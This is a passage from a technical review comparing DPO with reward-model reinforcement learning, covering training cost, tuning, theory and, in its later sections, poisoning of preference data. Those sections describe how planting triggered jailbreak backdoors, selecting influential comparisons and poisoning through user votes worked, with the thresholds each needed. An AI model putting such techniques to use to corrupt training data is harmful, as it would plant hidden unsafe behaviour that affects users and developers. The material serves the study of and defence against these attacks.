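DPO's clearest advantage is that it trains faster. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took Ivison and colleagues nine hours with DPO and about three days with PPO. Generating new responses took more than 95 percent of PPO's time. They cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating responses in larger batches, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The 60-hour run used the same setup as the PPO run that scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so repeated runs can apparently differ by half a point, which is a large share of PPO's average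 advantage of 0.7 points.

Neither method is reliably stable. Ivison and colleagues sometimes saw PPO collapse when they trained for more than one pass through the prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and reduced the problem by changing an optimizer setting. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO also needs surprisingly low learning rates.

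Tuning can decide which method performs better. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO solved 18.0 percent of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 34.2 percent for iterative DPO. Rescaling the estimated value of each action raised PPO's score to 38.1 percent, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4. They trained PPO for 16 passes through the coding data and kept the best checkpoint, but trained DPO for one pass because its performance deteriorated. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but report a single learning rate, twice the one that worked best for Ivison's team. On Anthropic's dialogue data, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's reward from 0.72 to 0.63, close to DPO's 0.60.

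The measured gap between PPO and DPO can depend on the judge. Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three passes through the prompts. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, kept rising. Its ability to follow precise instructions, such as a minimum word count, peaked after half a pass, and its maths accuracy peaked after one. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so PPO may have trained the policy to write answers that GPT-4 in particular prefers. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.1 on the full set of instruction-following tests.

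Newer results on human preferences also depend on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and measured how often each trained model beat the original, excluding ties. After fine-tuning, DPO won 82.0 percent of the time with Qwen and 54.2 percent with Gemma. A "direct reward" objective, which, judging by its name, trains on reward scores, won 73.8 and 75.9 percent. DPO was clearly ahead with Qwen, and direct reward with Gemma. Fine-tuning alone won 79.0 percent with Qwen, so DPO added little there.

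The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still cites two 2024 papers, one by Xu's team, for the claim that well-tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of offline DPO and PPO on the same human judgements using a large current model and tuning both methods equally.

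## Theory: models too simple and data too scarce

Passing comparisons through a reward model cannot add information to them, and under ideal conditions DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning reach the same policy. Yet models trained with PPO often did a little better than models trained with DPO on the same pairs. Fresh responses and tuning may explain part of the difference, but theorists have also examined the ideal conditions, which assume that the policy can represent every distribution over responses and that data is unlimited. Neither assumption holds in practice. When either fails, the two methods can perform differently, though the one with a reward model does not always do better.

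### Three responses and one adjustable number

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, keep the unlimited, clean data but restrict the policy. A class of models is misspecified if it cannot represent the true reward or the best policy exactly. Their example has one prompt and three responses, with rewards of 2 for the best, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

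best: e^(−θ), middle: e^θ, worst: 1

Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. With beta at 1, the implicit rewards are −θ, θ and 0, plus a shared constant. No value of θ turns these into 2, 1 and 0, so the policy can only approximate those values.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst one. Annotators choose the middle response 73 percent of the time, and DPO can match that rate only by setting θ to 1. This also cuts the probability of the best response from 33 to 9 percent and lowers the average reward. More data of the same kind would not help. The table shows how the result depends on which pairs dominate the dataset, with beta at 1. The last column is the average reward minus the KL penalty, the quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes.

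| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, mostly best against middle | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly best against worst | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
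| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

DPO can lower the average reward even when the imbalance is not extreme. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once more than about 65 percent of the comparisons are between the middle and worst options.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO always makes a compromise of this kind. Among the implicit rewards that the policy can express, it finds the one whose predicted choices are closest to the annotators', weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Shi and colleagues show that each step up the reinforcement learning objective is also a step towards a smaller squared error in the reward gaps between responses drawn from the current policy. Reinforcement learning therefore weights each pair by how often the policy would produce it instead of how often annotators compared it.

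With an accurate reward, reinforcement learning cannot produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference model. The reference model is always one of the available policies and incurs no penalty, so any policy that scores better on the full objective must have at least as high an average reward.

The argument depends heavily, however, on the reward model being accurate. A reward model restricted to the same one-number family would learn the same wrong rewards as DPO, and the two methods would then produce identical policies, by Swamy and colleagues' theorem about equally expressive models. Reinforcement learning does better in this example because its reward model can score each response separately. The reward model also needs some comparisons involving the best response, since it could not rank that response without them.

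### Adding slack to the DPO loss

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a separate trainable number to each stored response's implicit reward in the loss. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without restrictions, they could account for the whole preference and leave the policy nothing to learn, so AuxDPO requires their combined effect to be zero in every direction in which the policy can move.

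In the three-response example, this means the best and middle responses must have the same extra number. AuxDPO then fits the true rewards exactly, with θ at −0.5 and extra numbers of 1.5 for those two responses and 0 for the worst. The answer no longer depends on how common each pair is, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. The best response gets a probability of 51 percent, compared with 66 percent under reinforcement learning. The difference remains because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as beta grows and the policy stays close to the reference model.

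In experiments on three small models, AuxDPO ranked new pairs better than DPO in every test. Gopalan and colleagues also scored Llama 3.1 8B's written answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The original model got 25.4 percent right. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1 percent with DPO, 31.7 percent with IPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the model got 46.6 percent right with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, where a theory of restricted policies predicts the largest gain. They did not run reinforcement learning, so the experiments do not show whether AuxDPO performs as well.

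Full fine-tuning fits the theory less well. A large model has far more weights than its dataset has responses, so the directions in which those responses would move the weights are probably all independent. The exact constraint would then force every extra number to zero, and AuxDPO would become ordinary DPO. The version for large models avoids this by replacing the constraint with a penalty and keeping the extra numbers away from zero, but it is then unclear why the method helps. Such a large model can also fit most of its training labels, so any misspecification would show mainly in how it treats responses outside the training data. The general proofs also assume a large beta, while developers normally use a small one.

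### When the reward model is the weaker part

Restricting the reward model can reverse the result. Shi and colleagues compare the methods with unlimited data in four cases, scoring each method by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
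| Policy model cannot | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can win |

Their example for the lower left cell is the same as Gopalan's, except that the first two responses are equally good, with a reward of 1 each. The policy can raise the probability of one only by lowering that of the other. Comparisons with the bad response push equally in both directions, so DPO leaves the policy where it started, with a one-third chance of the bad response. With beta at 0.1, reinforcement learning gives almost all the probability to one of the good responses. Gopalan and colleagues object that this case depends on a perfect symmetry between the rewards, which their own example does not need.

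Online DPO also gets stuck in this example, because newly sampled pairs push the policy equally in both directions. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens even with a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO imitate reinforcement learning. Sampling new responses therefore cannot compensate for every limitation of the policy.

In the upper right cell, the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model must give the bad response the average of the two good responses' scores, and its closest fit to the annotators' choices scores all three equally. Reinforcement learning then cannot raise the reward, so it returns the reference model. DPO, with an unrestricted policy and beta at 1, gives each good response a probability of 42 percent and the bad one 16 percent, which is the best possible policy.

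When the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, but not the true one, reward-model reinforcement learning and DPO perform equally well. Online DPO can outperform both because sampling from the current policy changes which pairs most influence the fit, sometimes for the better. If one model can express more rewards than the other but neither can express the true one, which method performs better depends on the task.

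Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak and also when both were weak, and they attribute the latter result to a reward model that was too limited. However, the strong reward model was the harmlessness scorer itself, so in those runs reinforcement learning used the true reward instead of learning one from comparisons.

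Even when both models can represent the solution, online DPO only approximates the path that reinforcement learning takes. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the policy fits them poorly. In the GPT-2 experiments, reinforcement learning's advantage grew as the factor multiplying the rewards increased from 0.4 to 4.

It is unclear which case describes a large language model. Developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy, and Shi and colleagues cite one with 6 billion parameters used to train a policy with 175 billion. The smaller reward model is not necessarily the weaker part, because the policy has the harder task of spreading its preferences over every token it writes. Shi and colleagues interpret several published benchmark results as examples of their cases, but those studies measured how well the policies performed, not what the models could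 represent, so other explanations remain possible.

### A condition on the reference model

Yang and colleagues, who studied reference models that strongly favor the rejected response, offer a different boundary between the methods. In their theorem, DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning have equivalent objectives if and only if every preference pair satisfies

log π_ref(chosen|x) − log π_ref(rejected|x) > −(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) / β

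This is the same as requiring the best policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. The condition fails when the reference model favors the rejected response too strongly.

The "only if" half of the theorem does not hold under the Bradley-Terry model that the paper assumes. The proof starts from the reinforcement learning solution and, for a pair that breaks the condition, shifts a little probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. This lowers DPO's loss, which is meant to show that the starting policy was not DPO's optimum. But the same shift would lower the loss for any pair, whether or not it breaks the condition, because the proof counts only the labels on which the chosen response won. If the argument were valid, the two methods would never agree, which contradicts the "if" half of the theorem.

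Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the lower-reward response, and those labels stop the gap from growing. In the earlier case, beta is 1 and the reference model gives A a probability of 1 percent and B 90 percent. The true reward gap is 1 in A's favor, so annotators choose A 73 percent of the time. At the reinforcement learning solution, B is still 33 times as likely as A, and DPO's average loss over both kinds of label is 0.58. If training made A and B equally likely, the loss would rise to 1.22. DPO's optimum is therefore the reinforcement learning solution, even though this pair breaks the condition. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the best policy favors.

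With a single label per pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whether or not the condition holds. The condition is of practical interest because it identifies pairs for which the target policy of both methods would still favor the rejected response.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5 percent of pairs broke the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with beta at 0.1. That figure probably overstates how often the reference model prefers worse answers. They compared the probabilities of whole responses, which shrink with every added token, so a good long answer can easily be less probable than a poor short one. The average reward gap in their data was only about 0.02. With a gap that small on the Bradley-Terry scale, annotators would choose the better response about 50.5 percent of the time, which suggests that the reward scores were not on that scale.

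A poor reference model can still cause problems in practice. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then used it as the reference model for DPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent. Their own method, which adds a margin to DPO's loss to make training push harder on such pairs, reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent. They did not test reinforcement learning from the same damaged models, but its KL penalty would also have kept the policy close to them.

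### Counting features and comparisons

With limited data, a method can do worse simply because it has more to estimate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and policies whose log probabilities depend in the same way on d_P features. Both models can represent the truth, and an ideal optimizer solves each training problem exactly. With n comparisons, the reward that each method loses through estimation error grows roughly as

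reward-model reinforcement learning: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn)

Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty holds them near the reference model, and that loss grows with beta.

Suppose the reward depends on 100 features, the policy depends on 10,000, and the dataset has a million comparisons. Nika and colleagues suggest setting DPO's beta to √(d_P / n), which is 0.1 here. Up to constants, the estimation error is 0.01 with a reward model and 0.1 with DPO. DPO would need 100 million comparisons to match the reward model's error.

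The reward model's advantage depends on the reward having fewer features than the policy. If both had 100 features and beta stayed at 0.1, a million comparisons would give an error of 0.01 with a reward model and 0.001 with DPO. This is because DPO's error falls faster as data accumulates at a fixed beta.

Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. Reward-model reinforcement learning then has an extra error that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra error is multiplied by beta, so developers can shrink it by lowering beta, but they then need more comparisons. A reward class that fits the true reward poorly therefore favors DPO, as in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

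It is unclear what numbers to put in these formulas for a large language model. A reward model's final layer may have only a few thousand weights, but developers usually train the whole network beneath it, as they do with a policy. The number of trainable weights is then little help in predicting how many comparisons it takes to train either model.

### Why a simple reward can require a complicated policy

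Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features and can both represent the truth. The gap arises because the reward model scores a finished response, while the policy writes one token at a time and must choose the first token based on what is likely to follow.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and only the second affects the reward. A good second token earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. After the opening X, the reference model writes a good second token 90 percent of the time, and after the opening Y it does so 10 percent of the time. The openings themselves have no value. Yet with beta at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of X over Y by

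(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 2.2

The reward model only needs to learn that the second token matters. The policy also has to learn which openings tend to lead to good endings, which depends on how the reference model tends to continue each opening. So a reward that depends on only a few features can require a policy that depends on nearly all the available features.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a two-token task in which only k of the first token's d features affect its reward. They measure the average squared error in the reward gaps of the training pairs after n comparisons.

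| Method | Error, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Reward model that may use only k features | k log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on large weights | √(k log d / n) |
| DPO | d / n |

If there are d = 10,000 features and only k = 10 of them matter, k log d is about 92, so the first reward model would need roughly a hundredth as many comparisons as DPO to reach the same error.

That advantage is proven only for the first kind of reward model, which has to search for the right set of features, and the search quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Developers could use the penalty instead, but its guarantee is weaker. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO cannot do better than d/n also applies only once n reaches about d², which is 100 million comparisons in this example. With that much data, the penalty's guaranteed error is about ten times DPO's. With less data,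 there is no proof that DPO must do as badly as its rate suggests.

Real rewards may also be less simple than the example. Shi and colleagues cite work in which an effective reward model used 4.2 to 7.5 percent of its features. With 4,096 features, a typical width for an 8-billion-parameter model, the formulas then give a saving of only about 1.6 to 2.9 times. Standard reward-model training doesn't restrict the number of features, so it may save less.

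The two-token proof does not extend directly to longer responses, but the reason behind it does, and an experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support. They trained GPT-2 Large both with DPO and as a reward model, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for general quality or safety. The reward model did better than DPO as the number of pairs fell, though both had fitted at least 85 percent of their training pairs. This is the expected pattern, but the experiment did not vary how many features the reward depended on. The implicit reward's reliance on exact wording, which Razin and colleagues identified, could also produce this result.

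### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues suggest a more general version of this idea, that judging a response often takes a simpler rule than writing one. If so, a method that first learns the judging rule and then finds the best policy for it chooses from far fewer policies.

Suppose annotators follow one of 16 simple rules, while the policy network can represent about a billion policies. Each comparison can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so identifying the rule takes at least 4 comparisons, while identifying one of the policies takes about 30. Once the rule is known, reinforcement learning can search for the policy that best satisfies it, which requires computation but no more labels.

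This does not contradict the fact that a reward model cannot add information, because it contributes an assumption that the annotators' rule is simple. The policy learns more from the same labels if that assumption is right, but learns an oversimplified rule if it is wrong, as in the example where a restricted reward model scored all three responses equally.

The argument requires that the rule be simpler than the policies that satisfy it, and that training need fewer comparisons to find simple rules than complex ones. Swamy and colleagues' own theorem shows that using a separate network is not enough. Both conditions provably hold in the two-token task, but only for a reward model designed to look for few features.

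Their summarization experiment fits the hypothesis, since online DPO beat offline DPO without any new human judgements. The reward model may have learned a rule that offline DPO did not, but training on fresh responses could also explain the result.

Shi and colleagues cite further results from Swamy's team as evidence that a policy needs a larger network than a reward model does. They also interpret results with Pythia 1.4B as showing that online DPO adds little when the policy model is too limited. On this reading, a reward model makes a good policy easier to find but does not let online DPO overcome the policy model's limits.

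Razin and colleagues' route-finding experiment challenges part of the hypothesis, because it shows that a DPO model can judge responses well even when it cannot write them. The experiment does not contradict Swamy and colleagues' claim about the quality of the policy's own responses.

The hypothesis is most convincing for tasks such as route finding, where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. It is less certain for human preferences, because detecting that a medical answer omits a critical caveat requires knowledge of the caveat, just as writing the answer does. But a reward model that starts from a language model may already contain that knowledge, so the rule it learns from the comparisons could still be simple. That rule is probably simpler than the change the policy needs for some tasks and not for others, and nobody has a reliable way to measure this for a large model.

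## Training on poisoned comparisons

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns. Developers buy comparisons from large pools of annotators and collect votes from users, so a hostile contributor could plausibly supply a small share of the preference data. In most experiments, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word. The backdoor is hard to find because the model otherwise behaves normally.

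DPO trains the policy directly on poisoned pairs, whereas in reward-model reinforcement learning the pairs affect the policy only through the reward model's scores, which might filter out the planted behavior.

### A poisoned reward model and its policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who wants a model to comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger. They used Llama 2 and poisoned a random share of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows how often the reward models scored the safe response above the harmful one on test pairs.

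| Share poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning half a percent of the data, or 212 comparisons, made both reward models prefer the harmful response in most triggered pairs. The 7B model ranks about 73 percent of ordinary pairs correctly, so it would score about 27 percent on triggered pairs if the trigger reversed every judgement. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, its score was almost that low. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger never fell.

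The policy was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models, then had a clean reward model score the responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. With 4 percent of the comparisons poisoned, the policies still responded safely even when the prompt contained the trigger. The backdoor appeared at 5 percent for both sizes and was stronger at 10 percent.

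Raising the poisoned share of the data from 4 to 5 percent lowered the reward model's accuracy only from 30.4 to 28.2 percent, too little to explain why the backdoor appeared when it did. Rando and Tramèr point to two other effects of adding poisoned data. The reward model becomes more confident in its reversed judgements, and the policy trains on more triggered prompts, because reinforcement learning reuses the prompts from the comparisons. At 0.5 percent, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the policy earns a reward for harmful text only if it happens to write some.

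Training for longer lowered the share of poisoned data needed to produce a backdoor. With 3 percent poisoned, two passes of PPO were enough, but the backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5 percent, even though the two passes included more triggered prompts (about 2,550, compared with about 2,130). Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts used to train the policy. Three percent was also enough in a single pass when all the poisoned comparisons were about one harmful topic, but the backdoor then had little effect on other topics.

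Once the general backdoor reached the policy, it worked on prompts and topics absent from the training data. Fine-tuning alone on the same data did not have this effect, even when 10 percent of the data was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr credit reinforcement learning for the difference, which fits the earlier evidence that a reward model passes on general features of its data more readily than exact text. But DPO can also plant general backdoors, so reinforcement learning is not required. Fine-tuning also doesn't use the rejected responses, which could partly explain why it failed.

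The attacker benefited because nobody checked the labels and the reinforcement learning stage reused the poisoned prompts. If developers used separate prompts for that stage, the trigger might never appear during the policy's training, but Rando and Tramèr did not test this. They found their pipeline fragile, and some trained policies produced poorly formatted or useless text.

### Random and selected examples in DPO

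In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues poisoned the same dataset and trained three 7-billion-parameter models on it with DPO. In some runs, they poisoned random comparisons. In others, they assumed the attacker had a copy of the model trained on clean data and used it to select comparisons with a large influence on training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2 7B.

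| Share poisoned | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, poisoning a selected 0.5 percent of the comparisons had the same effect as poisoning a random 4 percent. After two passes, poisoning the selected 0.5 percent had almost no effect.

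The 0.5 percent result looks weaker on a second measure, for which Pathmanathan and colleagues used a clean reward model to score how much worse the responses became when the prompt contained the trigger. After five passes, poisoning a selected 0.5 percent of the comparisons had 58 percent of the effect of poisoning a random 5 percent with Llama 2, 45 percent with Mistral and 40 percent with Gemma. With Mistral, it took a selected 1 percent to exceed the effect of the random 5 percent. Still, the selected 0.5 percent was enough to make the models noticeably more harmful.

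The selected comparisons also depended on the model. Almost none of those selected for Llama 2 were selected for the other two models, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent. An attacker without access to the right model would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Lowering beta made the attack more effective.

Without a trigger, the attacker needed far more poisoned data. Clean comparisons never contain the trigger, so they don't directly train the model's response to it, but without a trigger each reversed label competes with correct labels on similar prompts. In tests on Mistral, poisoning a selected 25 percent of the comparisons had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50 percent. Random poisoning worked as well as selected poisoning only once it reversed half the labels, which removes the preference from the data altogether.

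### Comparing 0.5 percent with 4 percent

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO because an attack on DPO needed to poison 0.5 percent of the comparisons, while attacks on PPO needed at least 4 percent in the study by Rando and Tramèr. But the attacker in the DPO case used knowledge of the model to select comparisons, while the PPO figure is for random poisoning. Random poisoning of DPO required about 4 to 5 percent, close to the 5 percent for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe both methods as fairly robust to random poisoning.

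The training also differed. The main PPO runs made one pass through the prompts, and a second pass lowered the threshold to 3 percent. The DPO runs made two to five passes, and the 0.5 percent result depends heavily on the later ones. The DPO runs also trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, so updating the whole model might have given a different threshold. The two teams used different test prompts and did not share a definition of a successful attack.

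A fair comparison would also give the attacker inside knowledge in both methods. Rando and Tramèr tried something close to this against their 7B reward models. With 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, the informed attacker did worse than random poisoning, reducing the reward model's accuracy to 49.1 percent rather than 42.5. With 3 percent, the informed attacker did better, reducing it to 29.0 percent rather than 38.2, and from 4 percent up the difference was small. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from efficient attacks. These results give that idea some support, but the two informed attackers used different models to select data, and an attacker designed for PPO might do better.

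In an appendix, Pathmanathan and colleagues report a test in which they poisoned a random 10 percent of the comparisons and set beta to 0.1 for both methods. DPO trained for two passes, while the other method trained its reward model and its policy for one pass each. The results were similar. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods, but 10 percent is about twice the share that either needs for a backdoor, so the test could not show whether their thresholds differ. A more informative test would use lower rates and poison selected comparisons as well as random ones.

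### Differences between base models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) show that a threshold measured on one or two base models may not apply to others. They poisoned 3 percent of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration, then trained 22 base models on the data with DPO. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean model did.

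| Base model | Average over four targets | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.0 | 2.1 to 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 5.6 to 86.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.0 | 18.5 to 76.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.9 | 4.3 to 95.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 81.9 | 64.8 to 97.5 |

At the same poisoning rate, an attack could fail almost completely or succeed almost every time. Model size did not reliably predict vulnerability. The larger Llama 2 model was much more resistant than the smaller one, while Qwen 2.5 was generally more vulnerable at larger sizes. For Llama 3 8B, changing only the trigger moved the result for one target from 5 to 97 points.

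The differences were smaller in a second attack, which poisoned 5 percent of UltraFeedback to make responses worse when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores never fell by more than 12.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate and found that the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the target rose roughly linearly with it. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied mentions of Tesla by about 2.6. The fitted curve suggests that a little poison changes this model only slightly. Phi-2 would mention Tesla in about 0.07 percent of responses with no poison, 0.2 percent with 1 percent of the data poisoned and 1.2 percent with 3 percent poisoned. Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even very little poison can change a model dramatically. The exponential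 growth must eventually level off, because mentions can't exceed 100 percent of responses.

Backdoors can also spread to triggers that were absent from the data. In one test, every prompt stated the current year, which was 2022 or 2023 in the clean comparisons and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned ones. After training, Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023, but about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It also scored low for later years that were not in the training data, with 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. The model had apparently learned to treat later years differently from earlier ones.

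The main experiments in *PoisonBench* all use DPO, and its comparison of five training methods on Llama 2 7B includes only direct methods. The attack lowered scores for helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 30.0 points with DPO, 22.7 with IPO, and between 27.6 and 28.6 with the other three. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack partly because it overfits less, which would be consistent with its finite target. But IPO's helpfulness on ordinary prompts differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO, so the poisoning also affected prompts without the trigger. Robust DPO, whose correction assumes random labelling errors, reduced the attack's effect by only 1.4 points.

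### Poisoning through user feedback

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can alter stored comparisons. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the answers but not write them. They mainly used KTO, a direct method that learns from single responses labeled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. In each main run, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned.

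Attacks meant to teach Zephyr 7B about an animal that does not exist raised the model's rate of choosing the false claim in two-option questions from 5 percent to between 51 and 65 percent, depending on the version. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 percent. Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would see nothing wrong.

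Choosing a false answer from two options is much easier for a model than producing it unprompted. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the models gave their original answers in every run with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 percent were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers only 16 percent of the time. The attack worked better at making the model write code with a particular security flaw, which appeared in 60 percent of its answers to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model can already do than to replace facts it has already learned.

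Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. A hundred poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false news 73 percent of the time. If this holds for larger datasets, adding clean feedback would offer little protection. Rando and Tramèr's conclusion about PPO seems to contradict this, but they increased the number of poisoned examples by repeating the same prompts, while Hillel and colleagues varied the number of distinct examples. Hillel and colleagues' result also comes from two-option questions, where the model already chose the false answer a third of the time.

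Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack about the invented animal with DPO on the same data. They report a rate of 11 percent on the two-option questions and 5 percent on open ones. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but KTO's rate on the two-option questions was much higher, at 51 to 65 percent. The difference could reflect the methods' settings as well as their losses, but the data alone did not determine how much of the false claim the model learned. The study did not include reward-model reinforcement learning.

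### A theorem that favors DPO

At the other extreme is an attacker who knows everything about the training process. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many poisoned pairs such an attacker must add to a clean dataset to make the trained policy nearly match a chosen target. They prove that DPO requires at least κ times as many as reward-model reinforcement learning. For single responses to a prompt, and leaving out a small tolerance, the factor is about

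κ = (λD² − 0.28N) / (λR² + 2NR)

Here N is the number of clean pairs, D is the distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference model's, and R is the size of the reward parameters that would produce the target policy. Both methods penalize the squared size of what they learn, with strength λ.

Suppose there are 1,000 clean pairs, λ is 1 and R is 5. At a distance of 100, κ is about 0.97, so DPO might need slightly fewer poisoned pairs than the other method. At a distance of 200, κ is about 4, so DPO needs at least four times as many. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target moves away from the reference model. The theorem provides no information when κ is negative, as it is at a distance of 10 or when the clean dataset is large enough.

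This example holds R fixed, but a more distant target usually also requires larger rewards. If the reward and the policy use the same features, R is beta times D. With beta at 0.1, κ is then only 0.48 at a distance of 100 and 0.98 at 200, and doesn't reach 4.8 until 1,000.

In this case, the advantage comes from the penalty. The policies in the theorem are log-linear, meaning their log probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the reward uses the same features, the DPO loss and the reward-model loss are the same function of the data. But DPO's penalty applies to the change in the policy's parameters, while the reward model's applies to the reward parameters, which are beta times as large. With the same λ and a beta of 0.1, DPO's penalty is 100 times as strong. If the two penalties were equally strong, an attacker would need the same number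 of poisoned pairs for both methods. Standard DPO has no such penalty, and when λ is zero, κ is negative and nothing follows from the theorem. A real difference between the methods could remain when the reward and the policy use different features.

The theorem also assumes an attacker with more power than any real annotator has, one who knows the clean data, the reference model and the training method, and can find two responses whose features differ in any desired way. This attacker adds new pairs without changing existing labels, whereas the attackers in the DPO and PPO experiments altered existing pairs. The theorem therefore does not contradict those experiments, and would be hard to use to predict the results for a large language model.

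### How many labels an attacker must flip

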